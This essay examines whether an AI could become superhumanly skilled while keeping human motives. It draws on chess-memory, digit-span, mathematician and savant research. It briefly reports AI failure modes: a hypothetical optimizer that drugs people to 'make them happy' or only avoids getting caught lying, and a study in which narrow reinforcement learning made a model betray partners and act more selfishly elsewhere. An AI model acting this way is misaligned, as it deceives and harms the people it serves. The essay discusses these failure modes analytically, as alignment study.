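# Extreme human skill and ordinary human motives: what experts show about separating ability from values

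## What is the argument from human experts?

The argument from human experts is that an AI system might become far more skilled than any person while its motives stay recognisably human. It is based on people who reach a level of skill at chess, mathematics or memory that almost nobody else can approach, yet seem to want roughly what everyone else wants. The argument matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because much of the fear about very capable systems concerns what they would try to do with their abilities.

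Skill here means the ability to get good results in a domain, regardless of what the person or system wants. A motive is anything that moves an agent to act. Motives include drives, which are innate (hunger, the wish for company), and values, which people learn and hold fairly steadily (honesty, a love of mathematics).

Miguel Najdorf, a Polish-born grandmaster who settled in Argentina, is a good first example. In São Paulo in January 1947, he played 45 games at once without seeing any of the boards, keeping every position in his head. He won 39, drew four and lost two in 23 hours and 25 minutes, according to Guinness World Records' *Most simultaneous blindfolded chess wins (by win percentage)*. Najdorf had no substitute, but the rules let up to five opponents share a board and leave when they liked, as long as one stayed, according to *Najdorf’s Only Surviving 1947 Opponent?* (2009).

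Najdorf's wants were much less unusual. He was abroad at a tournament when war broke out in 1939, and his family was in Poland. The chess.com profile *Don Miguel* quotes a 1972 interview in which he said he had hoped newspapers in Germany, Poland and Russia would report the exhibition and a relative would read about it and get in touch, but none did. (Now I Know's *A Creative Way to Check on a Mate* attaches the same remark to an earlier display, over 40 boards in 1943, so he may have had both in mind.) He also wanted recognition. Winter's *Miguel Najdorf (1910-97)* mentions an interview from that same January titled "I am Going to Be World Champion". He needed rest, and Barden (2011), in *Marc Lang catches the eye by breaking world blindfold record*, notes an interval in which he changed a soaked shirt and rested his eyes. ChessBase describes him as a successful businessman, but this is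 weaker evidence that he wanted money, since people go into business for many reasons. These are anecdotes about one man, but they describe someone with an extraordinary ability and some very familiar wishes.

### How a language model gets its skill

The AI systems at issue are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous, mostly human-written collection. Good prediction takes some grasp of the people who wrote the text. A model that can continue a judge's ruling, a teenager's diary and a villain's monologue has learned to simulate three rather different characters. A character of this kind, with its own traits and aims, is a persona. Developers then train the model further so that one persona, usually a helpful assistant, becomes its normal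 way of responding. (The hypothesis that this later training mostly picks out a character the model already knew goes by the name of the persona selection model.)

*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* (Bostock, 2026) illustrates how a persona could affect both which plans a language model proposes and which one it picks. A robot running on a language model is trying to make coffee, and a baby sits between it and the coffee machine. With a friendly persona, the robot is unlikely to come up with the plan of kicking the baby aside. If it does, it will foresee that the baby would be kicked and choose a different plan.

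Much of the recent gain in mathematics and programming comes from another kind of training, outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each answer. A program scores the results by checking whether the code passes its tests or the proof is valid. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make whatever contributed to the successful attempts more likely and whatever contributed to the failures less likely. Because nobody has to show the model how a person would solve the problem, this training can strengthen methods that no human ever wrote down, and it does not have to stop at the level of the best human.

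The worry is that enough of this produces an alien optimizer, an imagined system that pursues its target by any effective means and shares no human motives. Byrnes (2026) explains how that might happen in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people). An algorithm that searches for whatever actions maximize an objective will turn mild aims into severe ones. "It is good if the human is happy" becomes a search for the surest way to make the human happy, and drugging the human is a strong candidate. "It is bad to lie" becomes "it is bad to get caught lying". Byrnes expects this of whatever system eventually goes far beyond human knowledge, but not of today's language models, which he thinks owe nearly all their ability to imitating people.

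In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) points out that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default. He also warns that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model with generally well-meaning thoughts to bend those thoughts to suit the objective.

### The steps of the argument

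Set against that worry, the argument from human experts runs like this:

1. Human skill varies enormously.
2. Human motives vary much less.
3. So great skill does not require strange motives.
4. A language model starts out with human-like motives, or at least with a persona that behaves as if it had them, because it learned from human text.
5. So a language model might gain inhuman skill and keep those motives.

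Najdorf's example alone is enough to prove step 3. The first two steps add some assurance that an expert picked at random would probably be similar to him. Step 4 is a claim about pretraining, not experts, so someone could accept every claim about grandmasters and still reject it.

The main problem is the word "might" in step 5. Steps 3 and 4 give fair support to the claim that the outcome is possible, but facts about what grandmasters want don't show that it is likely enough to plan around. For that, the argument needs a further reason to think that training for skill leaves motives unchanged.

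Human experts are very good by human standards, but the fear concerns systems far more capable than they are. We can extend the evidence by looking at the species instead of the individual. Byrnes observes that people invented language, science and industry with the brain design they already had in Pleistocene Africa, and without training data from outside. That is a far larger gain than the one between a chess club player and a grandmaster. He draws a different lesson from it, that goal-directed search is extremely powerful, but he also credits evolution with the social instincts that keep most humans from being ruthless.

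Another complication for step 2 is that we infer what experts want partly from how they behave under supervision. A grandmaster who cheats risks a ban, and a surgeon who operates for fun risks prison. Some of what looks like ordinary motivation in experts may therefore be the effect of external constraints, which a model would not inherit. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people.

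### Compatibility, independence and preservation

People who argue from human experts to AI may be making any of three claims, some of which are much harder to prove than others.

Compatibility is the claim that extreme skill and ordinary motives can exist in one mind. Najdorf's example is enough to establish it, and a thorough pessimist can accept it without becoming any less pessimistic. Byrnes more or less accepts it. He agrees that humans are intelligent and mostly not ruthless, and he hopes that programmers will find a way to build AI systems like that, but he says that nobody yet knows how.

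Independence is the claim that we can infer little about a mind's motives from its level of skill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this claim to TIME in January 2024. He said that the smartest people do not want to dominate the others and that the desire to dominate is "not correlated with intelligence at all". He gave himself as an example of someone who is good at solving problems but has no wish to be anyone's boss. The interviewer objected that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that evolution hardwired the urge into humans because they are a social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans lack it because they are not social and have no use for it.

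LeCun's evidence is his impression of people he knows, and he offered no measurements. Even if he is right, the independence of intelligence and motives removes one reason to fear AI, the idea that intelligence by itself brings a hunger for power. It gives no reason to trust AI, because a brilliant system could still have terrible motives. Philosophers of AI call the more general claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, the orthogonality thesis. LeCun's explanation doesn't support optimism either. If AI systems will lack the wish to dominate because that wish came from human evolution, then by the same reasoning they will lack kindness too. LeCun bases his own reassurance on a different claim, that people will set the goals of AI systems.

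Preservation is the claim that the process which raises skill leaves existing motives unchanged. The hopeful conclusion depends on this claim. Even if a model comes out of pretraining and early assistant training with decent, human-like motives, months of reinforcement learning could change them, and the other two claims have no bearing on whether that happens.

Training a language model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves in other settings. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model to earn as much as possible in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or to betray the other. The opponent was cooperative, and the model learned to betray it. The researchers then tested the model on the Dictator Game, in which one player decides alone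 how to split a sum, a measure of social value orientation, meaning how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff next to their own, and a narcissism questionnaire. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training.

That result doesn't count against compatibility, since a model could surely play the game well and still share a sum fairly. This model became less inclined to share fairly as a side effect of getting better at the game. But the training directly rewarded exploiting a partner, so the spread of selfishness is less surprising than it would be after training on geometry. The experiment shows that preservation can fail, but not how often it fails when the skill has nothing to do with other people.

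Fiora defends the claim in the comments on Bostock's post, predicting that the motivations developers strengthen during training will mostly persist as a model becomes more capable. She thinks rewarding correct mathematics mainly strengthens the ways of thinking that mathematics needs, which do not push a model toward any particular goal. She does worry that relentless reasoning might bring out traits of the relentless machines in fiction. Bostock argues instead that a human-like persona that grows through programming and maths problems will not grow as a person would, and so will not arrive at a person's values. Another commenter replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would face the same difficulty, since they would have no kind, superintelligent humans to copy either, and the method of enhancement might break something in them too. That seems right, and it is a reason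 to doubt that human motives would survive any amount of added ability.

Najdorf's case cannot settle whether training preserves people's motives. That takes a comparison of someone's motives before and after training, or at least a comparison of trained people with similar untrained ones, and a portrait of a grandmaster at 36 provides neither comparison.

### Who argues from people to AI

None of these writers defends all five steps. The list combines pieces from several of them, and the best-known piece is an argument about method.

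In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that humans are evidence about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to want what its designers intend. He credited his colleague Quintin Pope with the habit of first asking, when some part of the problem looks hard, how people manage it. Turner's example was the question of how to build a machine that wants to make as many diamonds as possible. Theorists had tried to answer it by reasoning about idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which Turner thought was an arbitrary place to start. Some humans already care about diamonds, so there must be a true causal explanation of how their brains came to do so, whereas no such explanation is guaranteed to exist for the idealised agent. He also expected the first general AI systems to form their values in a way much closer to human learning within a lifetime than to anything in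 the idealised models.

The argument from human experts does not show that skilled AI systems will be fine. Turner explicitly declined to argue that, because things work out tolerably with dogs and people, they might work out with something slightly smarter. He wanted to find the mechanism behind those outcomes, which a designer could then aim at diamonds or at human welfare. Without that mechanism, predicting how AI systems will behave from examples of pleasant grandmasters is the kind of extrapolation he was trying to avoid.

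Commenters raised good objections. One said that many researchers had already considered why people treat each other decently, and had concluded that the causes would not carry over. For instance, humans have roughly similar amounts of power, and a person who had always been able to win any conflict by destroying the other side would probably not be very considerate. Defenders pointed to parents, who have enormous power over their children, and to people who care about animals. They also noted that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight scaled up to aeroplanes that can.

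The defenders also calculated that picking the most benevolent person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, or ten halvings of the pool (2¹⁰ is 1,024). If so little selection makes a large difference in character, they reasoned, whatever produces benevolence in humans must have room to produce more of it. This is suggestive at best, because the most benevolent person in a thousand still has human abilities, and the calculation doesn't show what happens to benevolence when those abilities grow.

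The objection most relevant to preservation came from a commenter who doubted that human values are stable. He argued that people look stable because they are so limited, and that the stable parts would change if people could modify themselves without limit. His example was contraception. People used to want a bundle of things that included sex and children, technology separated the two, and later generations decided that the part they kept had been the real value all along. Turner's side disputed this description of how desires form. But the example is still a problem for anyone who claims that motives survived a big increase in ability, because the people who come after the increase decide which of the earlier motives counted.

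Turner and Pope wrote about human learning, while step 4 draws more on later writers, who stress how humanlike language models already are. In one online debate, a participant called these models distillations of human thought that pick up human biases along with human concepts, and denied that they were alien at all. His opponents answered that a perfect predictor could learn from the same text without thinking anything like a person. He conceded that a shared picture of the world does not guarantee shared aims, as everyday human quarrels show, and claimed only that human training data gives developers a much better starting point.

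The closest match to step 5 is a comment under Byrnes's essay. The commenter suggests an optimist would say that a language model with enough reinforcement learning could come to really pursue goals, and that those goals could still be human-like because the model started out imitating humans. The commenter thought Byrnes had not answered this argument, but also thought developers who tried to build such a model would probably end up with something ruthless by accident, unless they knew very well what they were doing or got extremely lucky.

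## What changes in a person who becomes extraordinarily skilled?

People who become extraordinarily skilled mostly acquire a large store of knowledge about one domain and learn to recognise at a glance which part of it applies. Psychologists reached this view largely by studying chess players, and later found much the same in people who memorise digits or calculate dates. This view matters for preservation, the claim that training for skill leaves motives as they were. Practice that enlarged some general power of the mind might well change what people want along with what they can do, but it is harder to see how practice that mainly adds knowledge of one domain would change their motives.

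### What a chess master sees

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose a move. As Chase and Simon recount in *Perception in Chess* (1973), he found no gross difference in how many moves the players considered or how far ahead they searched. Masters perhaps considered fewer moves, but they spent their time on better ones.

De Groot did find a large difference in memory. After looking at a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds or less, masters and grandmasters could typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares.

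Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds, then tried to rebuild the position from memory on an empty board. Most positions came from real games between advanced players. The researchers made the rest by taking real positions and scattering the same pieces over the board at random.

| Pieces placed correctly after one look (average) | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
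|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game, 24–26 pieces | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Real endgame, 12–15 pieces | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random middle game | about 2 | about 2.5 | about 3 |

(The random figures are estimates that Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, took from the original graph.)

The master did slightly worse than the beginner on the random boards. A master with a better memory in general should have done better on those too.

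The chess master recalled 16 pieces, fewer than the 23 or 24 de Groot reported, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. He complained that he couldn't get the sense of those. On nine calmer positions he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, against 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised the games behind four of the nine but recalled those positions hardly better than the others (83% against 79%), so he wasn't relying on memory of particular games.

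### Chunks and templates

He relied on chunks, which are groups of items that memory handles as single units. Short-term memory, what a person can hold in mind at one moment, has room for roughly seven units, but a unit can be large. Someone who reads English can glance at a short sentence and repeat every letter, but would fail if the same letters were shuffled. Similarly, a chess master sees familiar groups of pieces in a position where a beginner sees only separate pieces.

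Chase and Simon found the edges of the chunks by timing how players placed the pieces. Players put pieces down in quick bursts, and a pause of more than two seconds usually marked the start of a new chunk. Pieces within a burst tended to defend one another, stand side by side, or share a colour or type, while pieces on either side of a long pause had little more in common than chance would produce. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar kinds of arrangement, such as a chain of pawns or a king castled behind its pawns.

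The usual estimate is that a chess master knows some 50,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces. Masters find a position harder to recall in mirror image, which suggests that each chunk includes the pattern's location on the board.

The theory predicted that the master would recall larger chunks than the other two players, but about the same number of them. Instead, the master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks from each middle game, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, found a bigger problem for the theory when they showed players up to five boards for five seconds each. The players recalled a smaller share of the pieces as the number of boards went up, but the experts still remembered more than a short-term memory of about seven chunks should allow.

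Their solution was the template, a larger pattern in long-term memory with a fixed core and open slots. A typical position from a well-known opening might become a template. The player recognises the core, uses the slots to record how this board differs from the usual one, and then has only one thing to keep in mind. This helps explain how Najdorf could play 45 boards without seeing them, though the feat is still astonishing.

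The result on random boards also needed correcting. Gobet and Simon gathered 13 experiments and found that the strongest group of players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had three participants. Most of the other experiments were also too small to detect the difference on their own. The advantage is modest, about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions.

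The researchers argue that skilled players recall random boards better because of their chess knowledge, not a better general memory, since someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by luck. Their computer simulation, which had learned patterns only from real games, also recalled random boards better as it learned more of them.

Psychologists still disagree about the details. *Expert Memory* compares chunking and template theory with two rivals. One gives more weight to search and evaluation, and the other proposes that experts learn to use long-term memory as an extension of short-term memory. But in all of these theories, much of an expert's skill comes from learned knowledge of chess.

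### How recognition guides look-ahead

The same patterns also help chess players choose moves. An experienced player has learned which moves tend to suit a pattern, so seeing the pattern brings one or two candidates to mind. For example, when a queen and rook are aimed at a castled king, the player thinks of a sacrifice, then imagines the position after the sacrifice and the likely reply. The king is now exposed, which is another familiar pattern, and it brings the next check to mind. The player looks ahead largely by recognising one position after another until reaching one that is clearly good or bad.

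De Groot may have underestimated how much masters calculate, perhaps because his positions did not call for deep search. Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar (2025), in *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, describe a later experiment that gave three difficult positions to three players of different strength, in which the stronger players searched clearly deeper. So masters do look further ahead when they have to, and one might suspect that this part of their skill is general reasoning ability.

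Much of a chess expert's skill carries over from one kind of position to another, but a surprising amount is specific to particular kinds. Vaci and Bilalić (2016), in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, report that experts working outside their specialism, for example on positions from openings they don't play, perform like people almost two standard deviations below them, a difference of nearly 400 points on the chess rating scale. The average player is rated about 1,500 and grandmasters more than 2,500, so a grandmaster who lost 400 points would still beat most people easily.

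Recognition can also mislead experts. When the first solution that comes to mind is mediocre, an expert often gets stuck on it and performs like a player three standard deviations weaker. This would be hard to explain if expert play came mainly from careful, general-purpose search.

### The student who could repeat 79 digits

Chess masters have usually played since childhood, so nobody knows what their memories were like beforehand. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) avoided this problem in *Acquisition of a memory skill* by training a beginner, a student volunteer they called S.F., who had ordinary intelligence and an ordinary memory. He listened to random digits, one per second, and tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. He practised for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, for over a year and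 a half.

At the start he could repeat about seven digits, like most people. At the end he could repeat about 79.

S.F. was a keen runner, and he began to hear groups of three or four digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages for groups that didn't make sensible times, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3 years. Once he had too many groups to keep in order, he arranged them into larger groups, which gave him a kind of outline to follow as he recalled the list.

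The researchers then switched from digits to letters, and his span fell back to about six. Hundreds of hours of practice had given him a large set of codes for digits and a system for retrieving them, but had not increased the capacity of his short-term memory. Neither the codes nor the retrieval system helped him remember a string of consonants.

S.F.'s case shows why psychologists rarely find far transfer, which is improvement in one domain from training in a dissimilar one. Training helps with a new task to the extent that the same knowledge applies. Knowing running times helps with remembering digits, and knowing about castled kings helps in most chess games, but neither helps much with learning Spanish.

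Chess masters have no better general memory than the average person, even if they can play many games blindfold, according to a research review by Hearst and Knott cited in *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013). In 1927, Russian psychologists tested top masters and found that they did better than other people only when the material resembled chess. There is at least one exception, a strong player known as V.P. who also had an exceptional memory for other things. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed experiments that taught people chess or music or trained their working memory. The apparent benefits for other abilities shrank towards zero when the comparison group also did something new and engaging.

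### Does general ability matter at all?

Intelligence matters for chess skill, but not much among people who are already good. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This means that about 6% of the variation in skill goes along with differences in reasoning. The link was stronger among children and unrated players than among adults and rated ones. Vaci and Bilalić describe the same pattern, in which intelligence helps at the beginning, and practice and motivation matter more later.

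Practice is also only a partial explanation. Scherbakova and colleagues cite an estimate that hours of practice account for 26% of the variation in chess skill, and another that fluid intelligence accounts for 16% of the variation in memory for chess. These figures come from different studies of different groups, so they can't be added or ranked.

The correlations do show that skill depends partly on the rest of the mind. A child who reasons well will probably learn chess faster, but learning chess seems to improve general ability very little. The argument from human experts depends only on this second point, because it is about whether becoming skilled changes the rest of the person.

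### How mathematicians use older brain circuits

Mathematical skill might seem more likely than chess skill to affect the rest of a person, because a proof in topology is much more abstract than a chess game. People sometimes imagine that anyone who can follow such a proof has a different kind of mind.

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 scholars in the humanities and related fields who had reached the same academic level but had taken no mathematics course since high school. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Participants heard short statements and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. Seventy-two statements came from higher mathematics, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact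 group is bi-invariant", and 18 concerned general knowledge, such as what happened to debtors in ancient Greece.

The mathematicians and the humanities scholars both got about 64% of the general-knowledge statements right. On the mathematical statements, the mathematicians got 63% right, while the humanities scholars got 37%, barely better than guessing.

In the mathematicians, thinking about mathematics activated a network on both sides of the brain, in the parietal lobes (towards the top and back), the lower temporal lobes (at the sides) and the frontal lobes. Algebra, analysis, topology and geometry all activated essentially the same network. It barely overlapped with the areas that respond to language, but it included the areas both groups used for simple sums and recognising written numbers. Difficulty doesn't explain the result, because even the easiest mathematical statements activated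 the network more than the hardest general-knowledge ones.

Some researchers conclude that advanced mathematics builds on much older brain circuits for number and space. Infants and monkeys use some of these circuits to judge quantities. In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) found that blind mathematicians use the same network as sighted ones. Reading seems to reuse older visual areas similarly. On this view, someone who learns topology has found a new use for parts of the brain that everyone has.

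A study of children strengthens the evidence. In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) scanned 53 children aged five or six, then rescanned as many as they could one and two years later. At the first scan, sentences such as "three plus three is six" already activated an adult-like network. Over the next two years, the network responded more strongly to mathematics and spread a little into neighbouring tissue. The researchers don't know whether that tissue previously had a different function, and they note that the children had probably learned some arithmetic at home or in preschool.

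Neither study shows what training does to an adult. Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* quotes the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari, who took no part in the research on mathematicians. He said nobody yet knows whether basic arithmetic influences advanced mathematics or the other way around. He suggested teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians and watching what changes. That would be something like the S.F. experiment with a brain scanner.

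The differences between mathematicians and other people may also extend beyond the mathematics network. *Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Mathematical Expertise* compared the two groups while they lay in a scanner with no task. Their patterns of connection differed in frontal, temporal and deeper regions, enough for a computer program to tell mathematicians from non-mathematicians with up to 91% accuracy. This is a reason not to assume that mathematical skill is isolated from the rest of the brain, though it doesn't show that mathematicians' wants or personalities differ from other people's.

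### Savants

Savants are striking evidence that a skill can be separate from the rest of a person's mind. A savant is someone with a developmental condition such as autism, or sometimes a brain injury, who has one ability far above their general level. Typical savant skills are naming the weekday of any date, doing rapid arithmetic, playing music by ear, and drawing detailed scenes from memory. Some savants with these skills need help with everyday life.

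Estimates of how common savant skills are among autistic people depend heavily on the definition. In *Savant skills in autism*, Howlin and colleagues (2009) found that 39 of 137 autistic people (28.5%) met one or both of their criteria. The first was a skill that parents described as outstanding and that was clearly above both the population norm and the person's own general level. The second was a score on one part of an intelligence test that was exceptional relative to both the population and the person's other scores. Older surveys gave a figure nearer 10%. The higher figure includes people who are very good at arranging patterned blocks, so it isn't an estimate of how many autistic people can perform feats like those in films.

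In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, Hughes and colleagues (2018) examined why some autistic people develop savant skills when most do not. They compared autistic adults with savant skills, autistic adults without them and non-autistic adults. The savants reported greater sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations, more obsessional behaviour, stronger technical and spatial abilities, and a stronger tendency to look for the rules behind a system. They also approached the task differently when the researchers taught all three groups to calculate weekdays from dates.

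These results fit several explanations of savant skill, and researchers disagree about which one matters most. One is based on perception. Mottron and colleagues (2006), in *Enhanced perceptual functioning in autism*, argue that autistic people tend to process fine detail unusually well and rely on it more. A child who notices the exact pitch of every note, or the regular way in which dates repeat, has better information from which to build a skill. Savants' sensory sensitivity supports this explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because many autistic people perceive detail this way without becoming savants.

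Another explanation is sheer repetition. Someone who would rather study calendars than do anything else will put in thousands of hours, even if no one calls it practice. The obsessional behaviour that Hughes and colleagues found fits this explanation. But Howlin and colleagues found no sign that people with more repetitive behaviours and interests were more likely to have savant skills. The two results may be compatible if it matters what someone repeats, since lining up toys teaches much less about dates than reading calendars does.

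Calendar calculation doesn't require autism. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, scanned a gifted calendar calculator who was not autistic. They found different patterns of brain connections for nearby dates, which he had practised more, and remote ones. Myers, Carey and Szűcs (2017), in *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children*, describe a study of two calendar experts, one with Asperger's syndrome (now classified as autism) and the other self-taught. Their brain activity differed considerably, which would be unexpected if both used a special calendar module. The study's researchers credited long practice and each person's choice of strategy.

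A third explanation is based on memory. Heavey, Pring and Hermelin (1999), in *A date to remember*, found that savant calendar calculators remembered material about the calendar better than comparable people did, but not other material. Chess masters and S.F. show much the same pattern. This suggests that these savants acquired an exceptional memory for dates as part of their skill, and makes it less likely that the skill came from a generally powerful memory.

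Shakuntala Devi was a stage performer, not a savant. The psychologist Arthur Jensen watched her find the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds, then tested her in his laboratory. Myers and colleagues report that her general abilities, including working memory, were unexceptional. Jensen thought she might be better than most people at storing things in long-term memory, but he attributed much of her skill to her love of numbers and the enormous amount of time she had spent playing with them as a small child.

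The most plausible account of savants combines these explanations. On this account, savants perceive the world in detail, which makes certain patterns attractive to them. Their intense interest leads them to spend many hours on those patterns, and they learn a great deal about a small domain. Researchers have not established how much each factor contributes, and the balance may well differ between a musician and a calendar calculator.

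Savants support the claim that skill is local more strongly than any grandmaster does, since their outstanding ability often exists alongside serious difficulties in other areas. But they are poor evidence that highly skilled people have ordinary motives. Many are absorbed in one domain to a degree that most people would find strange, and would choose a timetable over a party. The absorption may have come before the skill and helped to produce it, in which case the skill didn't distort their motives. Even so, anyone who wants examples of inhuman ability combined with everyday wishes should look elsewhere. (Being absorbed in calendars is also compatible with loving one's family and wanting lunch, and the research on savant skills says very little about those wants.)

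### From knowledge to motives

A master's 50,000 patterns are knowledge about how to win at chess. The master can use them to win a tournament, to lose believably to a young daughter or to write a newspaper column, and the patterns don't determine which. In the same way, S.F.'s running times helped him with any list of digits, whatever his reason for remembering it. If skill is mostly knowledge of this kind, a person can become extremely skilled without any change in what they want.

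This is a good argument that skill *need not* affect motives, but it doesn't show that becoming skilled leaves them unchanged. People who practise for ten years also win prizes, spend most of their time with other enthusiasts and perhaps neglect their friends. Any of these experiences could change a person, even if the knowledge itself could not.

There is also a hint that expertise goes along with a change in what people find engaging. Amalric and Dehaene found that while participants listened to the statements, the caudate nucleus, a deep brain structure involved in motivation and attention, responded to mathematics only in the mathematicians and to general knowledge only in the humanities scholars. Years of study may make a subject rewarding, or people may study what they already enjoy. The response may also simply reflect attention, since it is hard to attend to a statement one can't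 understand.

We can't tell from the scans which of these readings is right. Myers and colleagues complain that brain-imaging studies of mathematical talent are usually small, and that researchers often infer a mental process merely because a region was active. The mathematicians also showed a weaker response to faces in one visual area, but the researchers who found this warn that they don't know whether the difference affects behaviour or whether mathematical training caused it, so we can't conclude from it that mathematicians care less about people.

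The far-transfer experiments tested whether training in one domain improves *abilities* in another, so their weak results offer limited reassurance about motives, which training could affect differently. The language model that learned to betray its partner in a repeated game also became more selfish when dividing money, although it was trained only to play the game. A person who learns a narrow skill in a setting that rewards ruthlessness could likewise become more ruthless in general, with no improvement in memory or reasoning.

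None of these studies of chess memory, digit span, mathematicians' brains or savant skill measured anyone's values. The study of S.F. comes closest to the right design, since the researchers knew what he was like before the training and followed him until the end, but they tracked only his memory.

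## Do grandmasters and leading mathematicians want ordinary things?

Grandmasters and leading mathematicians seem to want mostly ordinary things, though they probably care more about some of them, and less about others, than most people do. The evidence is limited because psychologists have tested experts' memory far more often than they have asked what experts want. The most useful measurements come from a small study of chess masters, a long-running survey of exceptionally able Americans, and many studies that compare intelligence with personality.

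These measurements are relevant to the second step of the argument from human experts, that motives vary much less than skill. They are also relevant to independence, the claim that we can infer little about people's motives from their skill.

### Chess masters and delayed money

*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 Argentine chess players with 25 psychology students in Buenos Aires who did not play chess. The players were very strong, with an average rating of 2,405, and included seven grandmasters and nine international masters, the next title down.

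Three of the questions offered a choice between a sum of money now and a larger sum later, for example $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. These questions have no correct answer, since the choice depends on how much someone minds waiting. The players chose the later sum 49% of the time and the students 24%. The data were about 900 times more probable if a difference exists than if it doesn't (a ratio called the Bayes factor), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

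The researchers also asked about risk. Some questions offered a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with a higher expected value (the average payout over many tries), such as $1,000 for certain or a 90% chance of $5,000, which is worth $4,500 on average. The players took these gambles 59% of the time and the students 40%, but the Bayes factor was only 4.5. On two other kinds of question, in which the gamble was worse than the sure option, the results were close to uninformative. So there is only weak evidence that chess masters treat risk differently from other people. They also didn't always maximise expected value, since they turned down 41% of the gambles that were worth more on average.

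The result on waiting counts against full independence. If skill told us nothing about motives, then learning that someone is a chess master would not help us guess whether they would wait for the larger sum. In this study it would help quite a lot, because the gap between the groups was more than one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology. (With 25 people in each group, the true gap could be a good deal smaller.)

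The gap has several possible explanations, with different consequences for the argument about AI. One is that patient people may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it, since the game demands years of effort before it offers much reward. In that case independence is partly wrong, because we can infer something about a person's motives from their chess skill. But the patience came before the skill, so this explanation would not count against preservation.

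Alternatively, chess may make people more patient. Players spend thousands of hours thinking about positions that don't exist yet, which might make future rewards seem more real to them. That would also count against preservation, but only mildly, because a little extra patience is not a worrying change.

Income could also explain the gap. The researchers estimated that the groups had similar amounts of schooling and matched them on age and sex, but not on income. A student who is behind on the rent has good reason to take $3,400 now. If the students chose differently only because they were poorer, the result is not evidence for or against either claim.

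Another possibility is that the players waited because they did the arithmetic, in which case the groups differed in skill and not in what they wanted. An extra $400 for waiting a month is a return of nearly 12%, and anyone who could repeat that every month would almost quadruple their money in a year. Someone who notices this might wait without being especially patient. The players were certainly better at resisting a tempting first answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The players got 69% of such questions right and the students 25%.

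Finally, psychology students may be an unusual comparison group, and trainee accountants might have chosen differently. The researchers also didn't match the groups on intelligence, though they argue that matching would be appropriate only if intelligence causes the other differences. They measured everyone once, so they can't tell which of these explanations is right.

Chess players may also care more about doing well on puzzles. The same study included a planning task, in which people work out how to rearrange balls on pegs. The players solved 98% of the problems, compared with 72% for the students. Campitelli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which chess players spent far longer than non-players planning their answers to this task. The researchers wondered whether the players were simply more motivated, so they repeated the experiment with a time limit, and the players'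 advantage was no longer statistically significant. But a time limit also interferes with looking ahead, which chess players are good at, so the result doesn't settle whether motivation explained their advantage. Still, it would not be surprising if people who spent much of their youth playing chess were unusually keen to solve puzzles.

### What exceptionally able people say at 50

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, has followed several groups of talented people for decades. In 2017 and 2018, it surveyed two of these groups, whose members were then about 50. One was 334 people who had taken the SAT, a college entrance exam, at age 12 and scored in the top 0.01% for their age. The other was 525 people who had been doctoral students in 1992 at the best American departments for science, engineering and mathematics.

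Neither group consists of leading mathematicians, and a high score at 12 is a sign of ability rather than acquired skill. But about a fifth of each group had reached a position such as a tenured professorship at a major research university or a top job at a very large company. More than half of the childhood high scorers had a doctorate, compared with fewer than 2% of Americans.

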